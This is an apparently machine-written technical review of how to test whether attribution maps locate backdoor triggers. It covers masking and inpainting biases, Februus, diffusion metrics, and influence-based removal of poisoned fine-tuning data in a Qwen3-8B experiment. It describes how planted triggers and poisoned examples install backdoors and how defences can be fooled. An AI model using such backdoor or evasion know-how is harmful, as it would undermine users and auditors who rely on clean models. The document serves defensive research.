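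The tester also has to measure the attack success rate separately, because the standard score is accuracy on the whole test set. If 5% of the test images carry the trigger and the planted label, removing the backdoor completely lowers that accuracy by at most five percentage points. The masks also hide parts of the other 95% of images, which can easily have a larger effect on accuracy.

### Making the holes hard to see

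Rong and colleagues' solution is a fill called noisy linear imputation. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

Each missing pixel is filled with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, in which the four direct neighbours count twice as much as the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, the computer solves for all the unknown values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

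This fill made replaced pixels much harder to detect than a flat colour did. Pixels from a generative network were even harder to detect, but that network needed its own training and sometimes added false details, such as new markings on a dog. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes the ideal fill, which draws the missing pixels from their distribution given the visible ones. Edited images would then have the same distribution as real ones, and no model could tell them apart. The proof of this assumes a fixed mask, but an attribution method chooses the mask based on the pixels to be removed. Rong and colleagues note that an edited image and its mask cannot be fully independent when both are related to the label.

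If the filled images look ordinary enough, the original model can process them, so no new model is needed. Rong and colleagues call this version remove-and-debias. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the pixels ranked highest by noise-averaged integrated gradients, the method with the leaky masks. The original model's accuracy on intact images was 84.5%.

| Pixels removed | Average colour, retrained | Linear fill, retrained | Average colour, original model | Linear fill, original model |
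|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 14.7% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 10.9% | 24.6% |

With the average colour and retraining, removing half of the pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing a tenth, as one would expect if the new models were classifying images from the masks. The linear fill lowered accuracy by a further five to seven points. It also changed how noise averaging ranked among the four versions of integrated gradients. With the average colour, noise averaging ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were, but with the linear fill it ranked best in both orders.

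With retraining, the rank correlation between those two orders of removal rose from −0.01 to 0.61 over all eight methods. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 3,903 seconds for the standard test. The results were less clear on Food-101, a set of larger photographs, where the linear fill made the two orders agree more with retraining but slightly less without it.

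The high correlations apply to the ranking of methods, not to their accuracies. With half the pixels removed, the original model scored 22 points below the retrained one even with the linear fill, so the images were still unfamiliar to it. With 10% removed, the gap was only two points, which is encouraging for small triggers. Researchers still use the test as a check against leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

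Skipping the retraining is faster, and it also means the test runs on the backdoored model itself. This makes it a necessity test again, although the fill can still bias the result.

### A bias towards blurry masks

The mask's shape still has an influence even with a better fill. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random, without a model, from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area.

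| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Removing a block of pixels can hide a bird's whole head, but when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still show roughly what was there. A method that highlights compact areas will therefore tend to score better than one that highlights scattered pixels, even if its maps are unrelated to the model.

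Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. The data processing inequality implies that blurring a map without looking at the model or the image cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring lowered the retrained models' accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. With remove-and-debias, it improved the score in 78 of 81. Among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse.

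The 76 improvements alone do not prove that the test is biased, because blurring averages out noise and could make the top-ranked pixels a better guide to what the model used, even though the whole map contains less information. The random blocks are stronger evidence of bias because they cannot have become more accurate about any model.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the model. Their example is an image with two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to the first pixel. The map ranks each pixel higher half of the time, depending on which one the model is supposed to have used. The tester removes the higher-ranked pixel. If the first pixel is removed, a new model can only guess and gets 50% right. If the second is removed, the label is still visible and the new model gets 100% right. The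 average accuracy is therefore 75%.

Suppose a processing step adds the two scores, then assigns the sum to the first pixel and slightly less to the second. All the maps become identical and rank the first pixel higher. The new model's accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement even though the maps no longer depend on the model. The example is contrived, since swapping the two outputs would have made the score worse. But it also shows that when a model relies on a useless pixel, a map that correctly highlights that pixel gets the worst possible score.

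For a small trigger, the bias favours maps that cover more than the trigger. Removing 10% of a 32×32 image removes 102 pixels. A smooth map centred on the white square removes a block about 10 pixels wide, which may include part of the object, while a sharp map removes the square and 93 scattered pixels. The smooth map would probably lower overall accuracy more, even though the sharp map locates the trigger just as well. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps along with the scores.

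Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) propose a different repair in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. They object that deleting pixels is all or nothing, so accuracy may not fall until every relevant pixel is gone, regardless of the order of deletion. Their method subtracts a scaled copy of the attribution map from the image, adds a little noise, and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to make the image look realistic again. A new model is trained on these images, and the score is the number of images misclassified at at least one of the subtraction strengths tried so far.

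Park and colleagues tested this score on artificial data with a known correct answer. The score got worse as they added more noise to the attributions, while remove-and-retrain and remove-and-debias did not separate good attributions from bad ones. Without the diffusion step, the new models learned from traces of the subtracted maps, so the leak returned. The method still evaluates a new model, and a diffusion model trained on poisoned data might restore part of the white square. Park and colleagues accept deleting pixels as reasonable for ranking individual pixels, which is close to what someone looking for a patch trigger wants.

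### Removing training examples instead of pixels

Deleting whole training examples avoids holes, but it tests a different claim, that certain examples taught the model its backdoor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tried it on Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Of these, 500 contained the words "Review Set" and a trigger phrase, with a planted wrong answer. Another 500 contained "Practice Set" and the trigger phrase, with the correct answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer on 80.9% of prompts that contained both "Review Set" and the trigger.

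Li and colleagues scored every training example by its estimated influence on that behaviour, deleted the top 500, and retrained with the same settings. TracIn gave the best results. It compares the direction in which an example pushed the model during training with the direction that strengthens the behaviour. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| The 500 examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
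|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Top-scoring, gradient similarity on the planted answer | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Top-scoring, TracIn on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Top-scoring, TracIn on the planted answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest weakened the backdoor almost as much as removing all of the poison, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. The random deletion control showed that removing 500 examples and retraining does not by itself weaken the backdoor. The results also depended heavily on which behaviour was traced. Scoring examples by their effect on the whole response, which was mostly explanation, gave results that varied widely between runs.

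Redundancy can hide the effect here too. Removing the poisoned examples that gradient similarity found, more than a fifth of the total, made almost no difference because the remaining 388 or so were enough to install the backdoor. The number that must be removed depends on the model. In Li and colleagues' best case, the backdoor failed even though about 79 poisoned examples remained. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) found that a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply in a system that recognises spoken commands.

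Retraining is better suited to testing whether the model learned the backdoor from certain examples than to answering the question about pixels. The first question is about the effect of training data, so the natural way to answer it is to train without those examples.

A tester with access to the training data could test an attributed region the same way, by deleting every example that contains its pattern and retraining. In the running example, this would remove the 2,500 images with the white square, and the retrained model should label a stamped ship as a ship. As a control, the tester would delete 2,500 images without the square. However, the backdoor would also disappear if the pattern merely accompanied the trigger. Deleting every "Review Set" example from Li and colleagues' data would remove all of the poison, yet "Review Set" does not activate the backdoor by itself. The model answered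 about 94% of questions correctly when those words appeared without the trigger phrase.

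## How masking and inpainting distort the results

A tester who has no clean pixels to restore must fill the region with something else. A blank fill, such as black, grey, noise or blur, hides the region without reconstructing it. A generated fill uses inpainting, in which a program produces plausible content based on the surrounding pixels. Either kind can make a wrong region pass a necessity test or a right region fail it.

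| Fill | Error | How it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | False pass | The hole moves the output off the planted label while the trigger is still in the image | Measured in models without a backdoor |
| Blank | False fail | The fill activates the backdoor, or favours the target class for another reason | One measured case in a backdoored model, otherwise inferred |
| Generated | False pass | The generator alters pixels outside the region, or draws something that changes the label | Whole-image alteration measured in backdoored models, misleading new content in models without a backdoor |
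| Generated | False fail | The generator rebuilds the trigger from pixels that the mask missed, or leaves a trace that favours the target class | Inferred from how the fills work |

### How a hole can stop the planted output

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a tester who removes a region must fill it with something. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for the errors that follow when a model responds to the fill. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16×16 patches, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded an ordinary ResNet-50's labels. With a quarter of each image black, the labels were already largely irrelevant to the photographs. With half blacked out at random, they had shifted from a roughly even spread over the classes towards a few unrelated ones, including "maze", "crossword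 puzzle" and "carton". The labels also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

Masking can ruin a test of an attribution map. Jain and colleagues blacked out the top patches of four maps: a LIME map for the network being tested, one for the same architecture trained from a different random start, one for a vision transformer, and a random map. On ResNet-50, the predicted label changed at about the same rate for all four, so a tester would have concluded that the random map located the cause as well as the network's own LIME map did.

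The fill can also distort the attributed region before the test begins, because LIME makes its maps by blanking out parts of the image. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the maps agreed only slightly more than random maps did.

The shape of the masked region matters as well as its size. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that removing random patches from ImageNet photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important patches first. They attribute this to scattered black patches looking like a maze or a crossword, whereas the important patches form one connected block. Grey masks did less damage than black ones.

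A mask's shape can reveal what it hides, since a hole cut exactly around a dog still has the shape of a dog. This leak undermines remove-and-retrain, but it can also affect a model that nobody has retrained. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that training on masked images does not reliably prevent it.

None of these networks was backdoored, and a planted label may be harder to change than an ordinary one. Suppose a triggered ship has a logit of 12 for "aeroplane" and 4 for "ship". A hole over the buoy must then close a gap of 8 to produce a false pass. If the trigger is weak and the logits are 6 and 5, a small disturbance is enough. False passes from blank fills are therefore most likely with large holes and weak triggers, and the rates for ordinary labels do not apply directly to planted ones.

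### How a blank fill can keep the backdoor active

A white fill over the white square leaves the trigger intact, but a fill can cause a false fail without matching the trigger this closely. The backdoor in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* still worked when the trigger's grey pixels were brightened, so it might also have worked after a white fill. Sun and colleagues activated backdoors with patches that copied only a colour from an optimized image, which suggests that a plain block of the wrong colour could sometimes activate one too.

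Blur is risky because it can leave part of the trigger in the image. Averaging each pixel over a 5×5 window turns a 3×3 white square on a black background into a smudge with 36% of its original brightness. The same blur leaves the middle of a solid 20×20 trigger unchanged. A tester who uses blur should make the window considerably wider than the region.

A fill can also push the model towards the planted label without resembling the trigger. The white fill did this in the pen-mark experiment by Nikulins and colleagues, which is the one measured case in a backdoored model. Running the model on an image made entirely of the fill exposes the problem.

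A failed necessity test can also be correct, because someone can train a model so that its attribution maps miss the trigger, and then the backdoor doesn't need the highlighted region.

### Removing pixels without a fill

With a vision transformer, a tester can drop the image tiles that cover the region instead of filling it with a blank. Jain and colleagues found that this kept the distribution of labels roughly even, and that the transformer usually kept its original label even when large parts of the image were missing. When they repeated the comparison of four LIME maps this way, the model's own map changed the label fastest, while the random map and the one made for ResNet-50 changed it least.

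The method can only remove whole tiles. If the tiles are 16 pixels wide, testing a 3×3 trigger means removing at least 256 pixels, and the tester cannot remove just one column of the trigger.

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed an equivalent for convolutional networks, called layer masking, which carries the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills the border of the masked region with averages of the nearest visible values so the filters do not respond to an abrupt edge. After the convolution, it discards every output whose inputs all lay inside the masked region. With this method, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 70% when half of the patches were removed at random.

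Layer masking works on single pixels, which suits small triggers. But if the mask misses part of a white trigger, the method's averaging could spread the leftover white back into the rim of the hole. A mask slightly larger than the attributed region reduces this risk.

### Februus: masking, then inpainting

Februus is a defence that removes a suspected trigger from each incoming image and repairs the hole. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, describe the following procedure:

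1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the class that the model predicts, and scale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Select the area above a threshold and cover it with a box of neutral colour. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the dataset.
3. Fill the box using a generative adversarial network. This consists of a generator that produces images and discriminators that learn to distinguish them from real ones. Februus has one discriminator for the whole image and another for the filled area.
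4. Run the original, still backdoored model on the repaired image.

Doan and colleagues trained the generator on unlabelled images with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, so it needed no information about the trigger. They set each threshold to allow the largest removal that lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points.

The tests used CIFAR-10, GTSRB, BTSR (Belgian traffic signs) and VGGFace2 (faces). The triggers were flowers, Post-it notes and similar patches.

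| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
| BTSR | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

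Filling in the masked box matters because leaving it empty could lower accuracy by as much as 10%. The planted output stopped, the true classes came back, and the procedure hardly affected clean images. As a necessity test, this is good evidence that the masks covered the triggers. The figures do not include the result of masking an equally large region elsewhere in the triggered images.

Requiring the model to return to the true class is a demanding test when a generator must fill in the area a large trigger covered. With a Post-it note covering a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack success rate after repair was only 1.93%, but accuracy was 80.61%. The mask had removed the cause of the planted output, but the generator could not always reconstruct what the note had hidden. Requiring the true class would therefore wrongly fail the correct region in many of those images.

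In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), Do, Harikumar and colleagues reimplemented the method and got much worse results. No training script for the generator was available, so they used a standard OpenCV inpainting function instead. Performance depended heavily on the threshold and on which network layer supplied the Grad-CAM map. Later layers usually gave broader masks, which stopped more attacks but damaged more clean images. Higher thresholds gave smaller masks, with the opposite effects.

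They chose the settings that worked best for patch triggers and used them for every attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of patch attacks fell from 100% to 12.6%. But the procedure lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 45.7%, while Doan and colleagues had lost less than one point. For a model with no backdoor, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 62.0%.

The fill, the network, the triggers and the way of choosing the threshold all differed from those in Februus, so these results do not refute it. But they show that a necessity test built from the same parts can produce very different results for the same kind of trigger. A tester should therefore report how the result changes over a range of layers and thresholds.

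The method damages clean images because Grad-CAM highlights the main object, which is then cut out. In an image with a patch trigger, Grad-CAM often highlights the patch instead. A control that computes a new mask for the clean image therefore tests a different edit. If the mask covers the lower right corner of the triggered image, the tester has to mask the same corner of the clean image to measure the side effects.

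### A metric based on a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce more realistic fills than the older methods. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, used one to compare attribution methods on ordinary classifiers. For each image, they:

1. Find the classifier's two most likely classes, and continue only if the inpainting model can draw the second one recognisably.
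2. Average the attribution map over 16×16 patches, and mask the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of the image.
3. Have the diffusion model fill the mask, using the name of the second class as its prompt.
4. Run the classifier again, and give no credit unless it now predicts the second class.
5. If it does, multiply the score by a weight that depends on where the new attribution map points.

With $M$ for the masked area, and $A$ and $A'$ for the top-scoring areas for the second class before and after inpainting, the weight is

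$$w = \frac{|A' \cap (A \cup M)|}{|A'|}$$

It is the share of the new evidence for the second class that lies in the filled area or where the map already showed evidence for that class.

Cohen and colleagues judged each metric by how far it separated real attribution methods from random maps. They rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, then measured the difference between the methods' average score and the random map's score.

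| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Diffusion model | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The diffusion model gave the widest separation on the three convolutional networks, and blur did slightly better on the transformer. In a study, 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the new metric ranked highest when its rankings differed from those of the older metrics.

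A large distance from random maps is encouraging, but some of it may come from the shape of the mask. Diffusion models have difficulty drawing an object in scattered fragments, so any compact map may score better than a random one, even if it is unrelated to the classifier. A fixed blob in the middle of the image would be a better control. The weight would not detect a map that always highlights the same area either, because $A'$ would equal $M$ and the weight would be 1. People's preferences also don't show which pixels the classifier used, because they only measure how convincing the maps look.

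The metric also needs changes before it can test a small trigger. Its smallest mask covers 10% of the image, which is 102 pixels in the running example, while the white square covers only 9. The prompt asks for a second object, which adds evidence for a competing class. If that evidence overrides a weak trigger still in the image, a wrong region passes the test. A tester should ask for plausible background instead.

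### Generated fills that make a wrong region pass

Rebuilding an entire image can destroy a trigger even if no one selects a region. Do and colleagues show this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They trained it on clean images, then passed triggered images through it without a mask. The table compares this method with their version of Februus on CIFAR-10. Before either treatment, every attack succeeded on more than 99% of images.

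| Trigger | Attack success after masking | Correct after masking | Attack success after reconstruction | Correct after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 patches | 12.6% | 75.3% | 2.7% | 86.2% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 43.6% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 89.6% |
| Faint pictures over the whole image | 92.7% | 14.1% | 35.9% | 61.5% |
| Input-specific patterns | 49.5% | 28.1% | 20.5% | 71.8% |
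| Slight warping of the image | 98.7% | 11.0% | 34.9% | 63.9% |

Reconstruction almost eliminated the noise trigger, which the attack had blended in at only a tenth of full strength. It also disabled the clearly visible patches. If a tester's inpainting tool reconstructed the whole image this way, almost any masked region would pass the necessity test. The model would usually predict the true class again as well, so checking for that would not reveal the mistake.

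The risk of distortion depends on how faithfully the tool preserves detail. When Do and colleagues also tried a related filter with connections that copied fine detail straight from input to output, all five attacks still succeeded on almost 99% of images or more.

In the masking column, the noise trigger produces a different kind of doubtful pass. Attack success fell to 43.6%, so a test that only checks for the planted label would count 56.4% of the images as evidence for the masked region. But only 15.7% of all the images were classified correctly. About a tenth of the images belonged to the target class, so of the others, at most 17% can have returned to their true class and at least 39% must have moved to a class that was neither the target nor their own. Removing any part of the image may have weakened the trigger, since the noise covered all of it, but masking evidently did not restore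 normal behaviour.

Editing tools also differ in how much they change outside the mask. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared the requested masks with the pixels that changed in 368 edited product photographs. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5% for one tool, and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. In 37 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside it.

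Even resaving a file can alter a faint signal. Kuturin and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish AI-generated photographs from real ones, and an early version relied on traces of file compression. When they saved each image in eight ways, 59% crossed that detector's decision threshold at least once. For an improved detector, the figure was still 33%. A compression trace that training has linked to a label resembles a faint trigger spread over the whole image, although nobody had planted a backdoor in these detectors.

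The inpainting model that Cohen and colleagues used presents a similar risk. It works on 512×512-pixel images, so they enlarged each image before the repair and shrank it to 224×224 afterwards. This resizing affects every pixel and may or may not disable a given trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* found that shrinking and padding an image disabled one fixed patch.

The remedy for all of these side effects is to keep only the generated pixels inside the region. With $g$ for the generator's output and $S$ for the mask, the image to test is

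$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\cdot(1-S) + g\cdot S$$

The tester should save it without lossy compression. Every pixel outside the mask is then identical to the triggered image. Februus's training objective illustrates why this step is worth checking. The part that compares the generator's output $G(x,S)$ with the original image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\cdot(G(x,S)-x)\|_2\big]$$

An inpainting loss that counts only errors inside the mask does not by itself keep the surroundings unchanged. A tester can check the whole procedure by running it with an empty mask. If the planted output stops even then, something other than removing the region is responsible.

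Inpainting can add misleading content inside the region even when the original surroundings are pasted back. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models to fill in the middle of photographs, then ran captioning models on the results. One caption changed from "a man in a blue shirt" to "a woman in a blue shirt", and in another a plane became a truck. Inpainting also changed a vision transformer's attention most within the filled area. In a necessity test, an object added by inpainting could change the label even though the trigger remained intact outside the filled area.

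### Generated fills that make a right region fail

An inpainting program fills a hole based on the surrounding pixels. If the mask leaves part of the trigger visible, the program may fill the hole with more of the trigger. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same concern about ordinary objects, noting that a generator might redraw a dog's masked snout.

The linear fill from Rong and colleagues can restore much of a trigger when the mask covers only part of it. Suppose the trigger is the white square on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. The mask is the right size but lies one pixel too far in on both axes, so it covers four of the nine white pixels. Without the added noise, the fill gives those four pixels values of 0.35, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.79, which restores 55% of the brightness that the mask removed. The other five pixels stay fully white. If the mask covers only the centre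 of the square, the fill is exactly white and the trigger returns in full.

The model determines whether the partly rebuilt square activates the backdoor. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, darkening a trigger's grey pixels sharply weakened it, so a dim copy may fail. A generative network could produce a brighter and sharper copy than simple averaging, especially if its training images contained the trigger.

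The experiments on backdoored models do not isolate this effect. When Do and colleagues tried their version of Februus on handwritten digits, patch triggers still succeeded on 96.2% of images after inpainting. The masks may have missed the patches, or the fill may have rebuilt them. Repeating the test with the same masks filled in black would help distinguish these explanations. If black stops the planted output but the generated fill does not, the fill is probably the problem. Widening the mask by a few pixels would also help, because it removes leftover parts of the trigger that the generator could use to rebuild it.

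A generator can also leave a trace that affects the model's output. Kuturin and colleagues decided against diffusion inpainting because it would add the kind of trace that their AI-image detector is meant to detect. They did not measure how this would affect a deletion test, but their results on locally edited photographs suggest that the effect would vary between detectors. Their early detector classified 19 of 368 such photographs as synthetic, and the improved one classified 142.

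In a backdoored detector, the direction of the error would depend on the planted label. If the trigger makes the detector label real photographs as synthetic, the trace in the fill pushes the output toward that same label, so a correct region may fail the test. If the trigger makes it label synthetic photographs as real, the trace pushes the output away from the planted label, so a wrong region may pass.

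### Controls that match the edit

Because each fill causes different errors, a tester needs to repeat the edit in places where it should have no effect. SentiNet's inert pattern does something similar for transplants. For a necessity test, the most useful repetitions are:

- the same mask shape and fill in random places on the triggered image
- the same mask and fill on the clean counterpart
- the same mask and fill on the triggered image in a clean model
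- the whole comparison with several fills.

The table gives invented results for 100 images that a backdoored model classifies as aeroplanes with the trigger and correctly without it. The clean model classifies both versions correctly before the edit. The trigger is a faint square in the fourth row and a white square in the others.

| Edit | Planted output stops | True class returns | Planted output stops with the mask elsewhere | Label changes on the clean counterpart | Label changes in the clean model |
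|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct region, grey | 94 | 91 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong region, large black hole | 61 | 8 | 58 | 63 | 60 |
| Correct region, white | 5 | 4 | 3 | 90 | 3 |
| Wrong region, generator alters the whole image | 97 | 93 | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Mask misses the edge of the square, generated fill | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mask misses the edge of the square, black | 88 | 84 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The pass with grey fill is genuine, because the fill stops the planted output in 94 of 100 images when it covers the attributed region and in only 4 when it is placed elsewhere. The large black mask does almost as much damage wherever it is placed, and it also disrupts the clean model, so its 61 apparent passes are not evidence that the backdoor depends on the region.

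The white fill appears to have little effect on the triggered images because it replaces the trigger with a copy. On their clean counterparts, it changes 90 labels in the backdoored model but only 3 in the clean model. If most of the 90 change to "aeroplane", the fill is activating the backdoor, and the failed necessity test is not evidence that the trigger region is unnecessary.

When the generator alters the whole image, a region can falsely pass the necessity test. Most of the controls don't reveal this, because the model still returns to the true class and clean images keep their labels. Only the randomly placed masks reveal it, because they stop the planted output as often as the mask over the attributed region does.

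The last two rows use the same mask and show why one fill is not enough. Random placements and clean images contain no leftover trigger pixels, so they cannot show that the generator rebuilds the square, but switching to a black fill does. Agreement between a blank fill and a generated one is more convincing than agreement between black and grey, which could both fail for the same reason.

A small difference between the attributed and random regions may be due to chance, so it needs a confidence interval. Suppose that, in a test of 100 images with the large black hole, masking only works for the attributed region in 21 images and only for the random region in 18, where working means stopping the planted output. Masking either region works in 40 images, and masking neither works in the remaining 21. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The 95% interval runs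 from about −9 to 15 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage for the attributed region.

An investigator with only one suspicious image can use many random placements instead. Masking the attributed region may stop the planted output when masking any of 20 randomly placed regions does not. If the attributed region were no different from the random ones, the chance of this result would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%. But attribution maps often highlight the main object, and masking the object may change the label more often than masking a random patch of sky. The investigator should therefore include regions over the object among the controls.

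Kuturin and colleagues compared attribution maps with three controls that do not use the detector: a random map, a blob in the centre, and a map of the image's edges. An attribution map had to beat the best control, with the 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero. In the deletion test on the improved detector, the random map was the strongest control. Deleting the centre of a fully generated photograph lowered the detector's score less than deleting a random region did.

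Of the 17 maps compared with the random one, including the centre and edge controls, 12 beat it on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated images. No map beat it on the early detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Because that detector almost never gave the output that the maps were meant to explain, a deletion test on edited photographs had little effect to measure. This is another reason to run necessity tests only on images that activate the backdoor.

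They also found that the choice of fill could reverse a result. On the early detector, changing the fill from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of superpixel-based maps. No map had a clear advantage on that detector, so the reversal may partly reflect noise, but a tester who used only one fill would not have seen it.

The random regions should match the attributed one in shape as well as area. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results show that scattered holes can do more damage than a compact block, so comparing a compact attributed region with scattered random pixels could hide a real effect, while comparing a scattered attributed region with a random block could suggest an effect that isn't there. The simplest solution is to move the original mask, unchanged, to other positions in the image.

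An auditor may not have the clean version of the suspicious image, but other clean images can partly replace it. Applying the same mask and fill to 100 of them shows how often that edit changes labels or produces the target class. The auditor may also lack the trusted training data needed for a clean model. The random placements and alternative fills require only the suspicious image and the model, so there is little reason to omit them.

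## Trigger words and internal features in language models

In text, the region under test is a span of tokens. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels any news story that begins with "cf" as sport. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a classifier with a "cf" trigger, and the attribution scores concentrated on "cf". To test whether the word is necessary, a tester removes it from the story. To test whether it is sufficient, the tester adds it to the start of other stories. Both edits are easy, but removing a word can also move the words after it, break the grammar or change the meaning.

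### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

Researchers usually score these edits by the change in the model's confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard scores. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's label for a text $x$, and $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ its confidence in that label. Let $x_{-R}$ be the text without the attributed tokens $R$, and $x_R$ the text with only those tokens left. Then

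$$\text{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{-R})_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_R)_{\hat{y}}$$

Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the attributed tokens are removed, should be high because those tokens should include everything that supports the label. Sufficiency, the drop when only those tokens are kept, should be low because they should be enough to maintain the confidence. Suppose a model is 99% confident in "sport" for a triggered story, 4% confident without "cf", and 97% confident when "cf" is the only word left. Then "cf" has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.02. Hase and colleagues average each score over regions containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

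This sufficiency score is an easier test than a transplant, as is inserting pixels into a blank canvas. The tester should first check how the model labels empty text.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on each of two tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from test examples. Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger fall in accuracy suggested that the method had produced text less familiar to the model.

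| Method | What happens to the token | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the model cannot attend to it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | The model's own placeholder for a missing word replaces it | Among the best two |
| Deletion | It disappears and later words move up | Up to 4.7 points below the best |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its numerical representation | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token |
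| Averaging over substitutes | A language model proposes words to fill the gap | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last result is surprising because proposed words should give the most natural sentences. A likely reason is that natural words add meaning of their own. Filling the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" changes the evidence about the film, much as inpainting can add a misleading object to a photograph.

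Deletion also causes a problem when testing backdoors because it shortens the text. *MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor that activates when the input is long enough, whatever the words are. If an input is only just long enough, deleting any word stops the planted output, so every word falsely passes the necessity test. Replacing a word with a mask token leaves the length unchanged, so trying both edits reveals the error. Attribution scores are high around and after the point where the input passes the length threshold, but this is only a rough hint. *MetaBackdoor* treats the pattern as a correlation and uses controlled changes to the input to find the cause.

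### When the model has never seen a mask

Image classifiers can respond to the hole left by removing part of an image, and text classifiers can respond to a mask token. Hooker and colleagues objected that this makes it impossible to tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because the tester changed the input and that changed the output.

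Hase and colleagues' own objection is that a model cannot learn how to respond to mask tokens from training examples that contain none. Its output on masked text then depends largely on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings, which they group under the random seed and the model's prior.

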